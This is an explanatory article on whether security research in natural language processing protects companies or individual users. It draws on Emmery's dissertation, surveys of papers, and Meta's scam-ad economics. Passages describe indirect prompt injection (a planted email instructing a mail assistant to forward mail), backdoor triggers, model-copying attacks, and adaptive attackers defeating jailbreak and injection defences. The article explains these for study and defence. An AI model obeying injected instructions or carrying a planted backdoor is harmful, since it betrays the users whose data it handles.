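# User-centred and industry-centred security research in natural language processing

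## What security research in NLP is, and the complaint that it serves companies

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds software to analyse or produce human language. Examples include spam filters, translation systems and large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and can write, summarise, classify and reason in language. Security research in NLP studies how people attack such software, or use it to attack others, and what can stop them. In the Tilburg University dissertation *User-Centered Security in Natural Language Processing*, Emmery (2023) objected that most of this research protects the companies that run language services and does little for people who are harassed, impersonated or unmasked.

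A service provider (the company that runs a platform, model or other language service) can do a lot to defend its property. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three rival AI laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its LLM, Claude, so that they could train their own models on the answers. Anthropic traced the accounts through IP addresses and request metadata, in one case to individual researchers. It built classifiers to recognise the traffic pattern of such attacks, tightened its checks on the kinds of account the laboratories had exploited, and shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

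Someone who posts under a pseudonym may want to keep their age, gender and politics private. Software can guess all of these from how and what a person writes, which is called author profiling. Emmery and two co-authors showed in 2017 that a simple search for social media users who state their own gender yields enough training data for a gender predictor about as accurate as predictors built on carefully labelled text. The work took less than 24 hours on a four-core laptop, with off-the-shelf models. The writer has no request logs to inspect and no accounts to ban. Guessing what to change does not help much either, because a profiler may rely on punctuation, sentence length, particular words, emoji or grammar, and nobody can tell which without seeing the model. Encryption protects a message on its way to a chosen recipient, so it does not help with public posts, which anyone can read.

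### The parts of a threat model

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) defines NLP security as assessing how vulnerable models are to malicious attacks and developing countermeasures. This work relies on a threat model, which specifies the asset worth protecting, the attacker, the defender, and the access each side has.

In Anthropic's case, the asset is the abilities that make Claude worth copying. The attacker is a rival laboratory, which can send questions and read answers. The defender owns the model, keeps the logs and can close accounts. For the pseudonymous writer, the asset is a fact about a person. The attacker is anyone with a laptop and a copy of the posts. The defender has a home computer and the same posts, but cannot see the attacker's software.

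The standard vocabulary suits the company's situation much better than the writer's. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, set out the terminology that the US standards agency NIST recommends, and they address it to the people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems. For predictive systems, the sort that output a label or a number, they recognise three goals an attacker may have:

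- an availability breakdown, which keeps others from using the system;
- an integrity violation, which makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce the outputs that the attacker wants;
- a privacy compromise, which leaks restricted information from the system, such as its training data or its internal weights.

Profiling a stranger from public posts is none of these, because the profiler is doing exactly what its builder intended. And a writer who rewords a post to mislead the profiler is committing an integrity violation, which makes the writer the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues pass no moral judgement on such a person. Still, someone who learns the field from its standard terms will find it natural to ask how to make the model harder to fool, and will have to step outside those terms to ask how to help the writer fool it. (For generative systems, LLMs among them, the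 terminology has a further category, misuse. There the attack is on a developer's safeguards, though the eventual victim could be anybody.)

### Adversarial examples and access

The reworded post is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Suppose a classifier *f* assigns the label *f*(*x*) to a text *x*. An adversarial example is then a text *x′* that is close to *x* by some measure of similarity, while *f*(*x′*) differs from *f*(*x*).

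Researchers first developed this technique on images, which are easier to alter because pixel values can shift by amounts too small for a person to notice. Changes to an image have made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Text is made of discrete characters and words, so every change is visible, and the result still has to be grammatical and mean the same thing. People on both sides of a dispute can use the technique. An abuser can replace letters in an insult with symbols so that a filter misses it but readers still understand it. A writer can change wording so that software can no longer infer who wrote the text or what the author is like, which researchers call adversarial stylometry.

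How difficult this is depends on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, they know everything, including the training data, architecture and settings. Few real attackers know this much, and Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the model but may have query access, meaning they can submit inputs and see the resulting label or confidence score. They can then work by trial and error, replacing one word at a time and keeping each replacement that lowers the score. Grey-box attacks lie in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the training data.

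Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, since the attacker needs only the interface that ordinary customers use. Somebody hiding from a profiler usually can't query the model even that way, because they don't know who is running it. Emmery points out that such a user has no knowledge of the target model at all.

### Early work: guarding an organisation's text

The habit of putting the organisation first is older than LLMs. Atallah, McDonough and colleagues (2001), in *Natural Language Processing for Information Assurance and Security*, gave security specialists an early overview of what NLP could do for them, which they had presented at the New Security Paradigms Workshop in 2000. Raskin, Nirenburg and colleagues (2002), in *Why NLP Should Move into IAS*, made the same case to language researchers. (The "IAS" of the title is information assurance and security.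 Security here means preventing unauthorised use and detecting intrusions; assurance means guaranteeing that stored and transmitted information is authentic.)

Most of their applications concern documents that belong to an institution. One is downgrading, in which software generates a version of each classified text without the sensitive parts, so that a government agency or a business can share text from a "high" network with people on a "low" one. Another is watermarking, in which software makes small changes to selected sentences so that their grammatical or semantic structure encodes a hidden string, such as a statement of who owns the text. The meaning stays essentially the same, and only a holder of the secret key can read the string. Raskin and colleagues then treated recipients as potential leakers and proposed giving each one a differently marked copy ("Copy #47 issued to Jane Smith"),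 so that the owner of a leaked document can find out who leaked it.

One application does help ordinary people. Users pick weak passwords because they have to remember them, so Atallah and colleagues wrote a program that turns a random password into a jingle. For *shbvwwlo* it might produce "Sandra handled Byron's vault / William wasted Lana's ore", where the first letters of the words spell the password. In a tiny trial, which the researchers called illustrative, seven people learned two lines each. They all remembered both lines after three weeks, and one person had forgotten one line after six. The researchers admitted that the first version accepted only eight-letter, single-case passwords, a format that would weaken security if anyone adopted it. The example is useful mainly because it shows the interests of users and institutions coinciding. A strong password lets a student keep control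 of an account and keeps out an intruder who would have used it to reach the rest of the university's system.

The watermarking researchers reworded texts without changing their meaning, to tie each document more firmly to its owner or recipient. Ironically, a writer needs the same technique to hide from a profiler.

### Emmery's argument

According to Emmery, researchers typically place security in NLP in an information-security or forensic setting, which focuses on systems and data. They picture an entity that provides a service and wants to keep its data, including data about its users, secure. As examples, Emmery cites two overviews by Atallah, Raskin and their co-authors, and later work on finding sensitive information in large text collections, detecting malware, and securing the numerical representations that models compute from text. Attempts to categorise the field more broadly were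 recent when Emmery was writing, and did not yet cover harms directed at individuals.

Emmery argues that platforms often have no direct monetary incentive to protect individual users against outside threats such as online abuse, misinformation, impersonation and surveillance, even though these can do the public great harm. Corporate and consumer interests therefore "only partially overlap", and Emmery concludes that security research in NLP is predominantly "industry-centered, rather than user-centered".

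Emmery objects more to what the research produces than to its topics, and grants that industry-centred work may solve problems that matter to society. But researchers often do not release the resulting tools to the public, and they do not approach the method from a typical user's point of view. They may rely on computing power that even an average research laboratory cannot get, or run experiments for only one platform. Some pursue aims at odds with the public interest, such as improving invasive techniques.

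In threat-model terms, industry-centred research protects a service provider's asset and assumes that the provider will operate the result with its own resources. User-centred research starts from harm to an individual and assumes only the data, access, skill and hardware that person has. Emmery turned the user-centred approach into design criteria and tried them out on two problems, hiding an author's traits and detecting bullying.

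The interests of companies and the public partially overlap. A company that stops outsiders from extracting training text from its model also protects the people who wrote the text. Anthropic argues that illicit copies of Claude would probably lack the safeguards that keep people from using it to develop biological weapons. If that is true, the public also benefits from the company's defences. The interests diverge in cases like that of the pseudonymous writer. A third party who profiles somebody from public posts has not broken into any system, and the platform that hosts the posts has no financial loss it could measure.

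Emmery illustrates the framing with citations but does not count papers, so "predominantly" is an informed judgement. The statement about monetary incentives is plausible, but Emmery gives no source for it. Lent and colleagues offer some indirect support. They read 80 peer-reviewed NLP security papers from 2019 to 2024 and found that researchers disagree about what harms the work might cause, or whether it might cause any; 41 of the papers did not discuss ethics. They also observe that researchers in this area are not directly accountable to the people most affected by security breaches.

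Their survey does not show how much of the field is industry-centred, though, because Lent and colleagues found their papers by searching for "security" together with the names of attacks on models, such as "backdoor" and "inversion". This search would probably have missed a paper on helping someone block a harasser. The search follows from their definition of NLP security, and to that extent it illustrates Emmery's point about framing.

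### An older meaning, and some relatives

"User-centred security" already had another meaning. Zurko and Simon's *User-Centered Security* introduced the term in 1996 for security that has "usability as a primary motivation or goal". They were criticising a tradition that they thought was indifferent to users and, for example, gave people passwords that were either easy to guess or impossible to remember. By users they meant programmers and security administrators as well as members of the public. The US Department of Defense paid for their prototype, which helped people at an organisation write rules about who may open which files.

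That prototype is user-centred in the 1996 sense but would not be in Emmery's, because it enforces the organisation's policy. By contrast, the encryption program PGP serves the individual, who decides whose keys to trust. Zurko and Simon praised it for that but doubted that casual computer users could manage their keys safely. The older sense is therefore about whether people can use a security measure, while Emmery's is about whose interest it serves. The concerns overlap, since Zurko and Simon hoped for systems that let users choose the protection they want, and Emmery wants tools that work without expert adjustment.

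The contrast between industry-centred and user-centred research in NLP comes mainly from one dissertation, by Emmery. The concern behind it has a longer history in computer security, where the closest idea is "multilateral security". Pfitzmann (2006), in *Multilateral Security*, defines this as security for all parties concerned, with each party needing to trust the others as little as possible. Each party has its own protection goals, the parties negotiate where those goals conflict, and each can enforce what they agreed. On this view, a user may need protection from a service provider as well as from outsiders. Rannenberg (2000) presented the idea in *Multilateral security a concept and examples for balanced security*, at a workshop whose proceedings Zurko co-edited. At the same workshop, Atallah and colleagues presented their jingles and watermarks, which applied language technology to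 security.

Pfitzmann's remedies are hard to apply to language. Pfitzmann recommends that people prevent others from gathering their data wherever possible, since nobody can be sure of erasing it from a global network. This is sound advice for payment records or logs of who contacted whom, but it is little help to someone who writes in public, because the words a profiler needs are the same ones the writer wants people to read.

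## How to tell whom a piece of security research protects

It is easy to tell whom a study protects when it guards a company's model against copying or hides a writer from a profiler. Many studies fall somewhere between these two cases, and their introductions are a poor guide because nearly every defence benefits "users" in some sense. The experiments are a better guide, and five questions about them are enough to classify most papers.

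1. Whose loss does the paper count? The evaluation usually settles this, because it has to measure something: stolen model weights, leaked messages, insults that get through. Abstracts can leave it open. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify conference papers by their abstracts, and 37% of those on AI safety described no harm at all.
2. Who is the attacker? Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of language models that companies offer as online services. They observe that research on model stealing assumes a malicious customer and treats the provider as the victim, while research on encrypted computation assumes a provider who is too curious. A study that casts ordinary users as attackers is guarding something from them, though it may be another user's data.
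3. Who runs the defence? It could be the provider, a developer who builds an application on the provider's model, or the person at risk. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues examined, 30 work only if the provider builds them into the model or the software that serves it. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a systematic review of threats to LLM-based systems, likewise lists defensive strategies for developers to adopt.
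4. Whose data and computing does it assume? A defence may need server logs, model weights, labelled examples or a great deal of hardware. PUMA, for instance, is a protocol that lets several servers run a model together without any of them seeing the user's text. With a fairly small model of 7 billion parameters, it took about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of a word).
5. Who bears its errors? Any detector will raise false alarms and miss real attacks. According to Zhou and colleagues, an improved version of Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters against dangerous requests, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the share of live traffic that it refused by 0.38 percentage points. The provider pays for the computing. Customers with harmless requests put up with any mistaken refusals.

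A study is industry-centred if the answers about loss, operator and resources all point to a service provider, and user-centred if they all point to an individual. Any other combination is mixed, and it helps to note which answers differ, because those would have to change for the defence to be useful to a person acting alone. The answers about the attacker and the errors are a check on this classification, since a tool that one individual runs may still harm other individuals through its mistakes.

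### Five kinds of research

The table applies the questions to typical work of each kind. A particular paper may differ.

| Kind of work | Whose loss | Attacker | Who runs it | Data and computing | Who bears errors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing model copying | The provider's | A rival posing as a customer | The provider | The provider's logs, weights and servers | The provider; honest customers who lose access or features | Industry-centred |
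| Detecting backdoors | The deploying company's, then its users' | A supplier of tampered data or models | The company that trains or deploys the model | Training data or weights, and hardware for testing them | Users, after a miss; the company, after a false alarm | Mostly industry-centred |
| Training with differential privacy | That of people in the training data | Anyone who can query the model | The company that trains the model | The raw data and training hardware | People in the data; everyone who uses a less accurate model | Mixed |
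| Stopping hidden instructions from hijacking a mail assistant | The mail owner's | Anyone who can send a message | The provider or the application's developer | The model or the application's code | The mail owner | Mixed |
| Platform toxicity classifiers | That of people who receive abuse, and the platform's | Abusive posters | The platform | The platform's posts, labels and servers | Targets of abuse; people whose harmless posts it flags | Mixed |

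Model copying is the simplest case. Zhou and colleagues recount how researchers recovered one layer of OpenAI's production models for less than $20, using the scores the interface returned for possible next tokens. Providers then restricted access to those scores, which stopped the attack but also took a feature away from honest developers. Any benefit to the public is a by-product and is not part of how the defence's success is measured.

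A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Attackers can plant one by tampering with training examples or with the human ratings used in training. They can also buy expired web domains that a dataset's index still points to and put their own text there. Users of an infected product may be harmed, but searching for the trigger usually requires the weights or the training data, which the company has, so research on detection is usually industry-centred. Someone who downloads an open model also has the weights, and a detector that let them check the model on their own computer would be user-centred.

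Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from a system's output. Take two datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one record, and a randomised training procedure *M*. For every set of possible outcomes *S*, the procedure must satisfy

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

In differential privacy, when ε and δ are small, training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without a given record, so the model reveals little about that record. The trainer usually achieves this by limiting how much any one example can change the model and then adding random noise.

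The people in the data bear the loss here, but the company makes all the decisions. It holds the raw text, chooses ε and trains the model, so the people get no protection from the company itself. Their protection also depends on the rest of the company's system. Zhou and colleagues point out that output filters and the removal of duplicates can reveal whether a text was in the training data, even when the model alone satisfies the guarantee. Privacy measures also tend to reduce accuracy. In *NLP Privacy Risk Identification in Social Media (NLP-PRISM)*, Goswami, Naveen Kumar and Das (2026) tried masking names, altering text and adding noise in six social-media tasks. F1 scores, which penalise both false alarms and misses, fell by 1% to 23%.

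Research on hijacked assistants is harder to classify. An assistant that reads mail receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of each message as a single stream of tokens, and nothing in current models enforces a boundary between them. An attacker can therefore send a message containing an instruction, such as to forward other mail to an outside address, and the assistant may follow it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The mail belongs to an individual and the attacker is an outsider, so the research at first looks user-centred.

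However, providers and developers, not users, control most of the defences. Providers can train a model to ignore instructions that arrive inside data, and developers can restrict the assistant from outside the model. In a design called CaMeL, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, while another reads the untrusted messages but cannot choose any tools, so a message cannot change the plan. This makes the assistant less flexible for the user, because it cannot do jobs where the next step depends on the content of a message.

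Some products leave the last check to the user, who is supposed to watch the assistant and stop it if necessary. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, cite research that found such oversight largely ineffective at preventing privacy harms. When a mail assistant's other defences fail, its user loses the mail, and such defences fail more often than their first evaluations suggest. Zhou and colleagues describe a study in which attackers who adapted to each defence got past all twelve they tried, some designed to stop injection and others to stop attempts to make a model break its rules. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero.

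"Prompt injection" also covers attacks by the user. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions, perhaps to make the assistant reveal them, so a defence protects the developer's text from the user. The instruction hierarchy is a defence against both direct injections and those hidden in retrieved documents. It trains a model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a retrieved document. This ranking protects a mail owner from a stranger's message, but it also puts the developer's wishes ahead of the owner's. Two papers on this method could therefore count as protecting different parties, depending on which attack they test.

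Platform toxicity classifiers protect people from insults and threats, and the platform from losing users. The platform trains the classifier, decides how strict it should be and applies it to everyone. The classifier's mistakes affect some groups more than others. Goswami and colleagues, who reviewed 203 papers on social-media NLP, report that offensive-language models often flag dialect or culturally marked expressions as toxic. Silva and Oduro point to several papers with similar findings, especially about speakers of African American English. The classifier therefore protects some people but harms others when it wrongly flags what they write. If recipients ran the filter on messages they receive, they would control it instead of the platform, but it could make the same mistakes about dialect.

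### Does "most" hold up?

Emmery wrote that security research in NLP is "predominantly" industry-centred. Supporting that claim requires counting papers. Several groups have counted papers in neighbouring areas for their own purposes.

Mireshghallah and Li examined whether research on AI privacy matches the ways people's data is actually exposed. They collected papers from 2016 to 2025 at eight leading conferences: three on security, three on machine learning and two on NLP. They used GPT-4.1 to select 1,322 papers on privacy in modern AI systems and assign each to one of five kinds of incident. They then checked samples of 50 papers by hand and found that the model was right in 96% to 100% of cases when selecting papers and 96% when assigning incidents.

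| Incident | What happens | Research that counts towards it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data leakage | A model reveals text that it learned from | Data extraction, model theft, differential privacy, making models forget data | 48.4% |
| Direct chat leakage | Conversations escape through a provider's breach, policies or legal proceedings | Encrypted computation, training and running models on people's own devices | 43.6% |
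| Indirect attribute inference | A model guesses someone's traits or location from text or photos | User profiling and ways to prevent it | 5.8% |
| Indirect chat and context leakage | An assistant passes on private material that it is handling | Prompt injection, leaks from retrieved documents | 2.0% |
| Direct attribute aggregation | A model with web search gathers scattered facts about someone | Extraction of personal information from public data | 0.2% |

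The smallest categories fit Emmery's complaint well. Profiling is the main danger for someone who posts under a pseudonym, and it accounts for roughly 77 papers in ten years, many of them about older techniques. Aggregation, which can help a stalker, accounts for two or three. NLP conferences did better, with the three smallest categories making up 20% of their privacy papers, compared with 13.4% at security conferences and 4.4% at machine-learning conferences.

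The top 92% includes research that protects individuals as well as companies, so it should not be read as industry-centred. The largest category combines model theft, where the provider is the victim, with differential privacy, which protects people in the training data. Much of the research on direct chat leakage aims to protect users' text from the provider. This work is mixed mainly because it depends on the provider to run it. Zhou and colleagues looked at ten cryptographic or hardware mechanisms for protecting customers from a provider, and customers could adopt none of them without the provider's cooperation.

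Mireshghallah and Li did not sample conferences on human-computer interaction, so their figures may understate how much user-centred work exists. Rescriber, for example, appeared at CHI, a conference in that field, and comes close to Emmery's ideal. It is a browser extension that uses a small model on the user's own computer to find and remove personal details from a prompt before sending it.

Mireshghallah and Li think researchers give too much attention to training-data leakage, because they believe models rarely repeat pre-training text in a way that harms anyone. Zhou and colleagues' review reports mixed evidence. In a large evaluation, attempts to determine whether a given text was in a model's pre-training data did barely better than guessing. But one attack made ChatGPT emit training data at about 150 times the normal rate. The smaller datasets that companies use to adapt a model after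 pre-training are also at greater risk, as Mireshghallah and Li accept.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared what companies study with what universities study. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They then used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. The companies increasingly concentrated on training models to behave as intended and on testing them, mostly before release.

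Strauss and colleagues looked for research on harms that arise once a product is in use by searching the generative-AI papers for terms in eight areas: medicine, finance, commercial uses, misinformation, effects on behaviour, factual errors, copyright and disclosure. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. Together, these areas made up 4% of the companies' generative-AI papers and 6% of the universities'. Misinformation, which included spam and phishing, accounted for 8 company papers and 53 university papers. Behavioural problems, such as flattery and persuasion, accounted for 6 company papers and 16 university papers, none of which dealt with addiction or relationships with chatbots. Only four papers in the collection addressed moderation and filtering.

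These numbers show neglect of some harms to the public. They bear less directly on Emmery's claim, because company staff and academics can each write papers that protect either users or companies. Strauss and colleagues also had no search terms for harassment, stalking or impersonation. Their category for privacy and security includes both the theft of model weights and the misuse of AI for surveillance, so its size doesn't show whom the research protects.

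Of two counts from November 2026, the one by Zhou and colleagues comes closest to counting studies by whom they protect. They recorded each study's attacker and security goal and, for each defence, whether a customer could deploy it without the provider's help. An ordinary user with only query access was an attacker in 65 of the 120 studies. The provider, or an intermediary reselling its service, was an adversary in 20 of the 50 defences but in only 6 of the 70 studies that carried out attacks or measurements. Researchers thus often design defences against providers but seldom investigate what a dishonest provider could do. Customers can deploy six of those 20 defences on their own. Five remove sensitive material from a prompt or keep it on a local model, and one tests statistically whether a service is running the model it advertises.

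Even these figures overstate how much of the research protects individuals, since a "customer" may be a firm of software developers. For research on keeping models to their rules, the area with by far the most literature, Zhou and colleagues included only representative studies. They also covered only LLMs that people use as services. The five prompt-cleaning schemes are designed to hide text from the provider that receives it, so they don't help someone whose posts are already public.

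Silva and Oduro covered a much larger set of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, NLP and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,182 papers as AI safety and 4,226 as AI ethics. Harm to people or social groups came up in 11.3% of the safety abstracts and 77.8% of the ethics abstracts. Of the ethics papers, 949 were mainly about privacy and only 27 were mainly about surveillance and policing.

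Part of the contrast between the two fields comes from how they were defined. Silva and Oduro assigned discrimination and privacy-preserving training to ethics in advance, and limited safety to highly capable systems that someone might misuse or lose control of. AI safety in this sense also differs from security. The small number of papers on surveillance is better evidence of a contrast, but each paper could have only one main topic, so some of the 949 papers on privacy may also deal with surveillance.

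None of these four counts sorts papers by who benefits, so "most" remains unproven. A count that did so would be feasible despite the number of papers. *NLP for Social Good* (2025) describes a pipeline in which an LLM assigned 47,078 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research, to areas of application. Judging who benefits is harder, because an abstract may not say who would operate a defence or on what hardware. Zhou and colleagues worked from full texts, and whether a customer could deploy a defence was still one of the two points on which their coders agreed least.

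### Abuse detection under another name

A count of "security" papers also depends on how researchers label their work. NLP researchers have done a lot of work on online abuse, one of the harms that Emmery said security research neglects, but they usually don't label it as security. ACL Rolling Review's *Area Keywords at ARR*, a list of topics for papers submitted to NLP conferences, has separate entries for "hate speech detection", misinformation detection and "security/privacy". If hate-speech detection counted as security, the field would look much more concerned with individuals.

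There is a lot of research on hate speech. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, draws on a catalogue of 124 papers that introduced such datasets, in 25 languages. The catalogue includes only papers that produced data, and its coverage after 2023 is limited. Strauss and colleagues, who looked for moderation under the heading of AI safety, found four papers. They searched generative-AI research from eleven institutions, so the two counts are not directly comparable, but the difference illustrates how much the count depends on where someone looks.

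The objection seriously weakens the claim about volume, but it is a weaker answer to Emmery's complaint about who can use the results. A typical toxicity classifier is mixed, because a platform runs it with its own data. Relabelling papers on such classifiers as security research would enlarge the mixed category but not the user-centred one. According to *A survey of textual cyber abuse detection using cutting-edge language models* (2025), the vast majority of abuse research also concerns just hate speech and cyberbullying. Another hate-speech dataset would do little to help people who are harassed in other ways.

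The label can still affect how people do the work. A researcher who treats hate-speech detection as text classification may be satisfied with high accuracy on a fixed set of posts, while one who treats it as security ought to ask what abusers will write once the filter starts blocking them, and who controls its settings. But calling the work security does not guarantee that anyone asks these questions. Zhou and colleagues examined 20 defences meant to keep a model to its rules, and only five came with a full test against attackers who adapt.

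## Why companies' interests shape what gets studied

If research neglects harms to individuals, as Emmery argues, four factors could explain it. Losses from scams and abuse fall mostly on users, so a provider may have little reason to pay for preventing them. Companies employ or fund many NLP researchers. Researchers who take no company money still depend on company models and data. Conferences reward higher scores on standard tests, which suit some problems better than others. There is good evidence that who bears the losses affects how much companies spend on protection. It is harder to show that any of the four factors has changed what researchers study.

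### Losses that fall on users

Suppose users of a messaging service lose $20 million a year to scams, and a filter costing $3 million a year would halve this. The filter would prevent $10 million of losses, leaving users and provider together $7 million better off. But the provider compares the cost with its own share of the loss, which it bears through refunds, fines or lawsuits.

| Share of the loss that the provider bears | What the filter saves the provider | Result after paying $3 million | Does the provider buy it? |
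|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.2 million | $2.8 million worse off | No |
| 30% | $3 million | No difference | Indifferent |
| 50% | $5 million | $2 million better off | Yes |

More generally, let *L* be the yearly loss, *r* the fraction of it that a defence prevents, *C* the yearly cost of the defence and *s* the provider's share of the loss. Without the defence, the provider pays *sL*. With it, the provider pays *s*(1 − *r*)*L* + *C*. The second sum is smaller when

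*srL* > *C*, or equivalently *s* > *C*/(*rL*).

In the example, *C*/(*rL*) is 3/10, which gives the threshold of 30%. A defence is worth buying for everyone together whenever *rL* > *C*, but the provider won't buy it if it costs more than *srL*. At a share of 2%, the provider therefore won't buy defences that cost between $0.2 million (*srL*) and $10 million (*rL*), even though they are worth buying for everyone together.

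For a real provider, a defence may bring other benefits, *B*, such as keeping customers who would otherwise have left. It may also reduce revenue by *R*, if scammers are paying customers or the filter blocks honest ones by mistake. The condition becomes *srL* + *B* > *C* + *R*.

*R* can be large. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents in a series now collected on the Pulitzer Prizes' page *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta had projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. A narrower estimate, covering only scam ads with clear signs of fraud, was about $7 billion a year. Staff expected fines of up to $1 billion. A November 2024 document said that Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk, and that this almost certainly exceeded "the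 cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads".

Meta's staff also estimated that checking the identity of every advertiser would cost about $2 billion to introduce and might lose the company up to 4.8% of its revenue, or about $7.9 billion in 2024. Expected fines of $1 billion are far too small to outweigh that. Another internal analysis estimated that Meta could lose up to $9.3 billion if Europe and Britain made it liable for its users' scam losses, which is about as much as universal verification would cost. These are upper estimates for different territories, but they illustrate how much the decision to verify advertisers depends on who bears the loss.

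Meta disputes this account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads. He said Meta had later arrived at a lower figure but declined to give it. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025, and he denied that Meta's policy was to act only when forced. Outsiders can't check the figures in the documents or Stone's, so the documents are better evidence of how staff reasoned than of how much Meta earned from fraud.

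This reasoning affected technical decisions. Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% probability of fraud, and it charged suspected advertisers below that threshold more for their ads. Such a high threshold reduces the risk of banning honest advertisers but exposes users to more fraudulent ads. In early 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was told not to take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of revenue, according to the documents. Stone said this was not a hard limit.

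The documents also contain some direct evidence about research and development. One from 2022 described a "lack of investment" in automated scam detection. At the time, staff were focusing on scammers who impersonated celebrities and major brands, because these scammers upset advertisers and public figures. According to a planning document for early 2023, Meta was devoting so many resources to virtual reality and AI that it had ordered safety staff to limit their use of its computers. Stone said Meta had since greatly increased the number of people working on scam ads.

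### Rules that move the loss

If the provider's share of the loss matters this much, a law that raises it should change what providers do. Britain has tried this with banks. In an authorised push payment scam, a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer. Many British banks had joined a voluntary scheme to refund victims, but the bank holding the criminal's account generally paid nothing. Since October 2024, the firms that send and receive the payment have had to split the cost of refunding eligible victims equally.

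Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the British payments regulator, compared firms that had already been refunding victims with firms that had not. The incentives of the second group changed more. Both groups had increased their work against fraud since 2023. Six of the 12 firms that had not been refunding victims reported introducing or changing payment delays, compared with two of the 11 that had. Firms that had not been refunding victims also more often described building new capabilities, while the others mostly refined existing systems. The evaluators categorised firms' own descriptions and call this categorisation subjective, so the counts are only indicative.

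According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, evaluators attributed to the policy a fall of £73 million a year in losses and nearly 35,000 fewer scams. They estimated a short-term net benefit of £17 million to £29 million after firms' extra costs. Firms with the most fraud beforehand improved the most, as one would expect from the incentive argument.

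The formula implies that when two banks split a loss equally, neither will buy a defence on its own that costs more than half of what it saves, even if it would be worthwhile for the two together. The new rule may even have reduced the incentive to prevent fraud for a sending bank that had been refunding 85% of its customers' losses by itself, as Frontier Economics recognise. Grant Thornton's *APP fraud reimbursement scheme impact on payments firms* points out that payment firms serving businesses often pass the cost of refunds on to their corporate customers, which removes the firms' own reason to prevent fraud.

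Industry pressure also helped shape the rule. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* reports that the regulator had planned to cover losses up to £415,000 but cut this to £85,000 after parts of the banking industry raised concerns. The rule excludes card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency. A provider that pays for missed scams, but not for the inconvenience of delayed payments, also has some reason to block too many payments.

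The British rule makes payment firms bear the loss, but not the platforms where many scams begin. The European Union's payment-services reform would reach some of those platforms. Under a provisional agreement announced in November 2025, a platform that had been told about fraudulent content and failed to remove it would have to compensate payment firms that had refunded the victims. Such a rule raises *s* only for scams that somebody has reported, so it rewards fast removal more than early detection.

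Taiwan used fines instead, telling Meta it would be fined $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its total profits in Taiwan, and Meta quickly moved to verify advertisers there. In Meta's own tests in markets that required verification, scam ads fell immediately by up to 29%. Taiwan's government reported much larger falls over a year, 96% for investment scams and 94% for impersonation, but it had also built an AI system to scan ads and opened a portal for reporting them. Meta's systems then showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries. Meta acknowledged in an internal document that the harm would move along with the revenue.

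*Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US state brought a consumer-protection suit in October 2026, after the Consumer Federation of America filed a similar case in April and Santa Clara County filed one in May. Rhode Island wants penalties, refunds for consumers and the return of Meta's profits from scam ads. An order to return the profits would cancel much of *R*, because the company would no longer be giving up money it could have kept when it blocked a scam ad.

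The suit also concerns language technology, since Rhode Island alleges that Meta's AI advertising tools sometimes helped scammers. Horwitz had tested those tools for Reuters by placing ads that promised a weekly return of 10%. Meta's software offered ten variants, including one with the question "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and the promise of a "proven system". Horwitz declined them, and Meta ran the original ads.

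Meta's defence relies partly on Section 230, a US law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. The Consumer Federation replied that the law does not give Meta "sweeping immunity", according to MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026) reports that Meta has also argued that its terms of service never promised "the impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users. Awards in deception cases can be far larger than the fines Meta's staff expected. Two lawyers won $25 billion against the company at one trial, according to Law360's *How A Cigar Box And An Expert On Lying Cost Meta $25B*. If courts awarded such sums over scam ads, universal verification would seem cheap by comparison.

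These cases are good evidence that liability changes what companies spend on protection, but less direct evidence that it changes what gets studied. Much of the technology that British banks bought analyses transactions rather than language, and a bank that builds a better detector doesn't need to publish it.

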